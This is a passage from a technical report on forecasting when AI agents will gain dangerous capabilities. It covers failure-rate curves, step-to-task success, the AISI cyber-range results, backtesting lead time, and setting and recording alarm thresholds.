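In Hamilton's comparison of the last two curves, each fit seven models better than the other did. METR's data therefore provide little evidence about tasks on which an agent almost always succeeds, and neither curve gives a reliable 99% horizon.

### Does the failure rate really fall?

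A value of κ below 1 can arise even if agents don't get more reliable as they work. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate differs between tasks. The long tasks on which an agent still succeeds are then mostly those with low failure rates, so the combined curve flattens. Reading that flattening as growing reliability repeats the earlier mistake with averages. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant rates can produce METR's curve exactly whenever β is 1 or less, as in the table.

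Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a similar two-hour task once. If the rate falls during a task, passing the one-hour task twice is harder, because the agent must get through the riskier first hour twice. If the rate rises, passing the one-hour task twice is easier.

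In METR's more recent data, the median estimate for frontier models was that two passes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one pass on an 86-minute task, which suggests a rising failure rate. Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. In an earlier release of the data, all five frontier models showed a rising rate when the comparison used runs from different batches. But in the more recent release, the rise disappeared for all ten frontier models when the analysis used only tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated their times.

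The analysis also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks contain harder steps, the failure rate will appear to rise even if the agent works equally well throughout. Settling this requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, related step accuracy to whole-task success using a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects a mistake, the longest task it completes with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

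All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, saw its success rate fall below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual steps declined during the run. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more mistakes, so errors made later errors more likely.

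Larger models completed longer tasks but were no less affected by their own mistakes. Models that reason before answering were not affected by their mistakes. Of these models, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

Step success rates measured at the start of a run can overestimate success on later steps. Tests that start from prepared states can do the same, because a prepared state usually comes with a short, correct history. An evaluator can check for this by testing the same late step twice, once with a clean record and once with a long record of the agent's own work, including its mistakes.

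### A 32-step cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6 came out, averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts.

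An average number of steps doesn't determine how often an agent finishes. The table shows what four simple assumptions predict from the two averages.

| Assumption | Finishing rate at an average of 16 steps | Finishing rate at an average of 22 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has the same pass rate, and the first failure ends the run | 22% | 46% |
| The agent never fails for good, but works at a steady average pace until its tokens run out | 0.03% | 3% |
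| Every run gets stuck at the same step | 0% | 0% |
| Each run either fails at the first step or finishes | 50% | 69% |
| Observed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The first row is the simple product. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a pass rate of 95.3% per step, and 0.953^32 is about 22%. The forecast for Opus 4.6 would therefore have been about two completions in ten runs, with about a 9% chance of none. For Mythos Preview, the forecast was between four and five completions, and ten runs are too few to distinguish that from three.

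The second row is closer to how the test works, since a failed action doesn't end a run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the range and found that three were still gaining steps when they reached the token limit. But if Mythos Preview progressed at a steady pace, three completions would be very unlikely. Its three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps. One hard stretch that the model gets through 30% of the time would produce this pattern, and so would a mixture of strong and weak runs.

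To choose between these explanations, a forecaster needs to know how many runs reached each step, how many passed it and how many tokens they spent there. If no run gets past some step, there is no data on the later steps, and the evaluator has to start extra runs from beyond that step. Otherwise a forecast for the next model may depend entirely on untested steps.

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness on industrial systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

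### From step likelihoods to a task forecast

If current models never pass some steps, the evaluator can forecast success on those steps from likelihoods. Yu and colleagues measured likelihood at the decisive step of a coding task, and the evaluator can do the same at each milestone in the record of a successful run.

The evaluator then makes a two-stage forecast for each step and multiplies the resulting pass rates. The curve from likelihood to pass rate should use pass rates measured within the token limit, so that the forecast includes recovery from mistakes.

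The errors multiply too. The relative error of a product depends on whether the steps' errors are independent or shared:

relative error ≈ √(Σ (σᵢ/pᵢ)²) if the errors are independent

relative error ≈ Σ (σᵢ/pᵢ) if every step errs in the same direction

Here pᵢ is the forecast pass rate for step i and σᵢ is its error. The formulas work for small errors. The table gives exact ranges for the shared case.

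| Forecast | Error per step | Range if independent | Range if shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 90% | 3 points | 31% to 39% | 25% to 48% |
| 32 steps at 97.9% | 1 point | 47% to 53% | 36% to 69% |

The wide ranges are usually realistic because all the step forecasts use the same ladder and the same curve from likelihood to pass rate. If the curve overestimates the pass rate for one step, it probably does so for most of them.

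A simulation can account for both the error in the curve constants, which affects every step, and the error specific to each step. The evaluator draws one plausible set of constants, calculates every step's pass rate from it, adds separate noise to each rate and multiplies the rates together. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range for the whole task's success rate. The simulation should also let some runs be better than others, because multiplying average pass rates ignores that variation. The evaluator can estimate how large the variation is from repeated runs on tasks that the models can already do.

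One step often causes most of the uncertainty in the whole-task forecast. Suppose the forecasts for four steps are 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%, and the last could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. The product is 23%, but uncertainty about the last step alone means it could be anywhere from 8% to 46%. More testing of the first three steps would hardly narrow that range, so extra samples or hints should go to the fourth.

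The evaluator can check the method on a short part of the task that current models sometimes complete. If the product of the success rates for the first three steps is 20%, but 40% of whole runs get through those steps, the milestones probably leave out some routes or recoveries. If the product is also half the true rate for each later group of three steps, the forecast for a 12-step task will be too low by a factor of 16.

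## How much warning the trends gave, and how to set an alarm

These forecasts are more useful to a safety evaluator the earlier they become reliable. Suppose the loss on a task's correct answers starts to fall at 10^19 FLOP, forecasts of the first success are within a factor of two of the truth from 10^21 FLOP onwards, and a model first succeeds at 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The first success takes 400 times the compute at which the loss started to fall, but only four times the compute at which the forecasts became reliable, so the lead time is fourfold. Forecasts made before 10^21 FLOP could be off by more than a factor of two.

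### A falling loss with no forecast

Wei and colleagues (2022) measured the loss on correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks that Google's LaMDA models seemed to learn suddenly. Models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP scored close to the floor on all six, but their loss improved throughout that range. On the arithmetic task, scores rose only at about 10^23 FLOP, well after the loss had started to improve.

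The loss still gave no usable warning. On the three tasks where models had to write out an answer, the loss curve bent at the same scale where scores began to rise, and a trend fitted to the smaller models would have missed the bend. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the likelihoods of right and wrong answers rose together and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use the loss to predict when an ability would appear.

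On some tests, even the likelihood stays flat at first. Snell and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous metric based on probabilities and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise. This agrees with the loss thresholds reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Fine-tuning did give some warning on both tests, so other signals can change while the likelihood is flat.

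### A backtest that counts false alarms

To measure lead time fairly, the forecaster has to fix the rules before seeing how the larger models did:

1. Define success, for example as a pass rate whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 5%. A single pass is a poor definition if weak models sometimes guess right.
2. Define an accurate forecast, for example one that puts the compute needed for success within a factor of two of the true value.
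3. Choose the tasks without looking at the larger models' scores, and keep the tasks on which no model ever succeeds.
4. Reveal the models one at a time in order of compute. After each one, refit the curves and record the forecast, using only models and methods that existed at that point.
5. Measure lead time from the point after which every forecast is accurate, so that a lucky hit doesn't count.
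6. Count a false alarm whenever the method predicted success for a model that then failed, and a miss whenever a model succeeded without an accurate forecast beforehand.

Suppose the test has 40 tasks and the next model succeeds on 10 of them. The alarm goes off for 8 of those 10 and for 6 of the other 30. It catches 80% of the successes, but 6 of its 14 alarms are false. A backtest on only the 10 successful tasks would give the same 80% but couldn't reveal any false alarms.

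Most of the published evidence omits cases where models kept failing, so it is of little use for estimating how often an alarm would be false. Wei and colleagues picked their six tasks because scores on them had jumped, and Snell and colleagues used four benchmarks that larger models could already do. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main comparison any model family that scored zero throughout a benchmark, reasoning that the prediction would be trivial. But those cases matter for testing an alarm, because a method that predicts success in them has raised a false alarm. BIG-Bench could supply many such cases, since it had dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance when Wei and colleagues wrote.

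Even a good backtest relies on known outcomes to identify when forecasts became accurate. An evaluator watching a live trend has to use the stability of the forecasts so far and the method's past record to judge whether to trust the latest one.

### Lead time in compute

The table lists the leads measured so far and includes Meta's forecast for its flagship Llama 3 model, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). "At the floor" means none of the models in the fit had yet scored above the floor on the target test.

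| Forecast | At the floor? | When made | Lead in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, six BIG-Bench tasks | Yes | Retrospective | None | Loss improved, but gave no forecast |
| Snell and colleagues, MMLU | Yes | Retrospective | 4.3 times | Within 0.1 nats |
| Snell and colleagues, GSM8K | Nearly | Retrospective | 3.9 times | Within 0.1 nats, with one failure in between |
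| Snell and colleagues, CoLA | Yes | Retrospective | 2.3 times | Within 0.1 nats |
| Snell and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | Yes | Retrospective | 1.9 times | Within 0.1 nats |
| Snell and colleagues, APPS programming problems | Yes | In advance | About 4.6 times, if correct | Untested |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, hints on Delphi, GSM8K | Yes | Retrospective | 1,000 times before the target model | Within 3 points |
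| Van Adrichem and colleagues, chained loss fits on Delphi, GSM8K | Yes | Retrospective | None | 16 to 24 points off |
| Marin, Delphi's general loss | Not a pass-fail score | Pre-registered | 300 times | Within 0.2% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, ARC-Challenge | No | Not pre-registered | 3,800 times from the small runs | Slightly too low |

No forecast in the table meets all three conditions of starting at the floor, being fixed in advance and having a known result. The closest is for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Training a 325-billion-parameter model on the same text would take 4.6 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model. They had no larger Llama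 2 model to test the prediction on.

To measure their leads, Snell and colleagues withheld more and more of the later checkpoints and refitted their law each time. They then compared the compute behind the earliest successful forecast with that of the earliest checkpoint past the rise. On MMLU, these were about 10^22 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded. It failed narrowly, probably because of noise, but under the fifth rule above the lead would be shorter than 3.9.

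The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous, since an error that large could erase such a short lead. Four successful tasks are too few to estimate the miss rate well, because with no misses in four, the true rate could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 tasks without a miss.

The choice of tolerance matters for Delphi too. With logit-mixing hints, every forecast that van Adrichem and colleagues made for the largest model was within 6.6 points, including one from models with 5,600 times less compute. The forecasts stabilized once the fit included models with about 500 times less compute than the target. A tolerance of 7 points would therefore give a lead of 5,600 times, and a stricter one would give less. An error of 7 points is more than a quarter of the largest model's score of 25.9%.

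That lead is also measured from a model that was already solving a quarter of the problems. Delphi's scores rose above the floor at about 10^22 FLOP, only 100 times the compute of the models behind the 3-point forecast. An evaluator who wants to predict when the first real successes will come should use the factor of 100, and even that assumes the fitted curve is as accurate near the floor as it was at 10^23 FLOP.

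For Llama 3, the factor of 3,800 overstates how early the forecast was possible, because the accuracy curve also relied on Llama 2 models. The largest of these took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so if it was in the fit, the flagship used only about 45 times more compute. The lead should be measured from the strongest model used in any part of the fit, because the forecast couldn't have been made before that model existed.

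Llama 3's result also concerns a rise already under way. Snell and colleagues draw the same contrast with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4. They suggest that high-stakes decisions may also need forecasts that far ahead while scores are still at the floor. Only the hinted forecast for Delphi comes near such a lead, and it covers one benchmark and one ladder.

### From compute to months

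A lead in compute becomes a lead in time once we assume a growth rate:

years of warning = ln(lead) / ln(growth per year)

Growth here means growth in *effective compute*, which combines larger training runs with more efficient methods. If developers use five times as much compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

The growth rate is uncertain, so the table uses three. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) cites a projection that AI systems in 2030 could be around 10,000 times larger than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If "larger" refers to training compute, that is growth of about 3.7 times a year before any gains in efficiency, which is the table's slow case. The rates in the other two columns are assumptions: fifteenfold, as above, and fortyfold, from ten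 times the compute and four times the efficiency.

| Lead in compute | Growth of 3.7 times a year | 15 times a year | 40 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4.3 times | 13 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 100 times | 3.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |

A fourfold lead therefore gives between five months and a year of warning, and a thousandfold lead gives between two and five years. The formula assumes continuous progress, but a developer releases models in jumps. If each model uses ten times the compute of the last, and the point of first success falls at random between two of them, the chance that a model lands in the 4.3-fold window before success is only 63%. For a 1.9-fold window, the chance is 28%. If no model lands in the window, the developer goes straight from a model too weak for an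 accurate forecast to one that succeeds.

Checkpoints of the larger model fill in the gap, but they turn months of warning into weeks.

### What shortens the warning

The times in the table are upper limits, because a lead in compute helps only if someone trains and tests the small models in time. Suppose a developer starts on its ladder of small models four months before its large run ends, and needs two months to train and test them. It gets two months' warning, whether the lead in compute is 10-fold or 1,000-fold. The hinted forecast for Delphi gave no calendar warning, because van Adrichem and colleagues made it after Marin had finished training the largest model.

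A model at 10^20 FLOP takes a thousandth of the compute of one at 10^23, so with planning, a developer could keep a tested ladder of small models ready for each new recipe. For a hazardous task, writing and checking the reference solutions is more likely to cause delay than training the small models.

Post-training can eliminate the remaining warning. If it improves a model as much as a g-fold increase in compute would, a lead of L measured on base models shrinks to L/g. If g is 5, a lead of 100 shrinks to 20, and a lead of 4.3 disappears because the post-trained model succeeds before the forecast for base models becomes accurate. If compute grows fifteenfold a year, a factor of 5 shortens the warning by about seven months.

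The gain g can't safely be measured on small models. Wei and colleagues list techniques that help only above a certain scale. In one study, fine-tuning on instructions hurt models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less and helped only at about 10^23 FLOP. A later study found the benefit in smaller models of a different design, so the scale at which it appears isn't fixed. An evaluator who measured the gain on a ladder's small models could find that post-training does nothing, or does harm, and set the margin far too low.

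Better training data has a similar effect. OpenLLaMA's first and second versions differ only in their training text. Snell and colleagues found that the second version's scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA started to rise at a higher loss on the same validation text. Their method predicted this difference for MMLU using only the 3-billion-parameter models, so rerunning a forecast with models trained on the new data can account for the change.

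### What happens without a forecast

An evaluator who relies on pass-fail tests learns about a dangerous ability only after some model has it, and imperfect tests delay the news further. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of the delay. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and give the tests at each level u a detection rate r(u). If a system has passed a threshold y* and reached level y, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

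exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

In the illustration, severity runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and new systems become one unit more dangerous per time step. The results correspond to detection rates of 2 for good tests and 0.5 for weak ones. On average, good tests detect the threshold crossing half a step after it happens, and weak tests detect it after one and a half steps. If a step lasts six months, the delays are three and nine months.

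The delay grows if evaluators have few tests for dangers beyond the threshold. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the exponent for the weak tests at the top of the scale is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. The chance of never detecting the crossing is then exp(−0.9), or about 40%, compared with just under 10% before. For the good tests, it is still only about 10%. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, the chance exceeds 80% for both.

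These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that real detection rates are hard to infer from published evaluations. But the formula shows why a threshold needs good tests just above it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and harder ones. Estimates fall further and further behind when evaluators test only near the frontier, but evaluators who test only near a distant threshold see no trend on the way there and may be unprepared when a model crosses it.

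The model assumes that a test above a system's current level fails and adds no information. Likelihoods and hints can relax this assumption because they show whether a failing system is getting closer to passing. The same mixture of tests helps here too, because systems pass the easier tasks first, and those passes provide the data for fitting the curve from likelihood to pass rate.

Bova and colleagues leave false positives out of their model, so it can't show where to set an alarm. An alarm that goes off all the time would never miss anything, and the model wouldn't count its false alarms.

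### Choosing the alarm level

How sensitive an alarm should be depends on the costs of its two errors. Let p be the probability that the next model will cross the danger threshold, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off when p, the probability that the pass rate exceeds the threshold, is above 5%. That is the same as comparing the threshold with the 95th percentile of the forecast pass rate instead of the central forecast. If a miss would be 99 times as bad, the threshold should be compared with the 99th percentile.

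When a forecast is stated in compute or model size, the lower end is the cautious one. The APPS forecast had a central estimate of 325 billion parameters and a 5th percentile of about 250 billion, so an alarm at the 5% level should cover any model above about 250 billion. Snell and colleagues found that their distributions usually peaked near the true point and had a longer tail towards later success. That tail matters little for safety, though it makes the forecast look vague.

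The forecaster can estimate the percentiles with a *bootstrap*, which repeats the whole forecast on resampled data:

1. Draw a new set of test items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every model.
2. At each compute budget, draw at random from the models trained with different seeds.
3. Refit every curve and forecast the next model's pass rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the forecasts.

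Each draw of items must be the same for every model, because an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores together. Resampling seeds requires several models per budget, at least among the small ones, but the hinted forecasts for Delphi needed those anyway.

A bootstrap fails badly when every score is zero. Every resample is also all zeros, so the fitted curve stays flat and the 95th percentile is zero, even though this is when the forecaster knows least. The alarm rule should treat such a fit as no forecast, and require hints, fine-tuning or more attempts before anyone treats the result as reassuring.

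Resampling also doesn't detect a curve with the wrong shape. For example, the ordinary sigmoid on Delphi stayed far too low even after van Adrichem and colleagues added larger models to the fit. The forecaster should therefore use the wider of two ranges, the bootstrap range and the range of errors from a backtest over the same compute gap.

The next step is to set the elicitation margin. *Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance through post-training, better prompts or better tools. In an invented example, the alarm's danger threshold is a 20% pass rate. The pass rate is the standard sigmoid of z, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to z. The evaluator estimates that elicitation is worth a fivefold increase in compute, which adds about 1.05 to z.

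| Forecast for the next model | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| With the elicitation margin | 7.9% | 31% |

The alarm goes off only with the margin included, although the median forecast is well below 20% in both cases. The margin is uncertain, so it is better to draw it from a range in each bootstrap round than to add a fixed amount at the end.

The amount of warning depends on how often the evaluator repeats the forecast. With a 4.3-fold lead and a new forecast each time effective compute doubles, the first accurate forecast comes when compute must still grow at least 2.15-fold before the model succeeds. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that leaves more than three months. If the evaluator repeats the forecast only after every fourfold increase, as little as ten days may remain.

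Frequent checks on many abilities also produce more false alarms. If the false alarm rate in a backtest is 5% per check, checking ten abilities four times a year will produce about two false alarms a year. An evaluator can tolerate this if the first response to an alarm is modest, such as a week of hinted tests or more samples on the decisive steps. F is small for such a response, so the alarm for further testing can be very sensitive. F is much larger for delaying a release, so that decision needs a higher threshold and should usually wait for the further tests.

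The developer should write down the threshold and the response before anyone sees the forecast. Bova and colleagues warn of motivated reasoning under deadline pressure, where people dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal. They also suggest registering new tests in advance, along with the results to expect if the current estimate of danger is right and if it is too low. A forecast makes this easy because it already gives a pass rate to compare with the next model's test result.

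### Putting a forecast on record

Developers' safety frameworks usually tie their commitments to capability thresholds. Bova and colleagues describe METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies, under which a developer names in advance the abilities that would make a model too risky to train further or to deploy. Test results then become essential evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold. A likelihood-based alarm would be set to go off before that point, so that the developer could start the preparations the threshold requires.

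Meta and Marin published forecasts for school science, general exam questions, mathematics and programming, but not for any dangerous capability. The benchmarks they used are public and harmless, while publishing a forecast for a hazardous task could reveal which abilities a developer expects its next model to gain, and roughly when.

A developer can put such a forecast on record without publishing it. Before the large run ends, it can deposit the forecast with a regulator or an outside evaluator, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which does not reveal the forecast but would no longer match if anyone changed the text. After the model is tested, an auditor can compare the forecast with the result and publish only the size of the error. Such a record could also support the risk-tier estimates under the European Commission's code. An entry for a likelihood-based estimate would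 need to list the test and signal used, the largest model in the fit, the definition of success, the range, the elicitation margin, and the method's past misses and false alarms.
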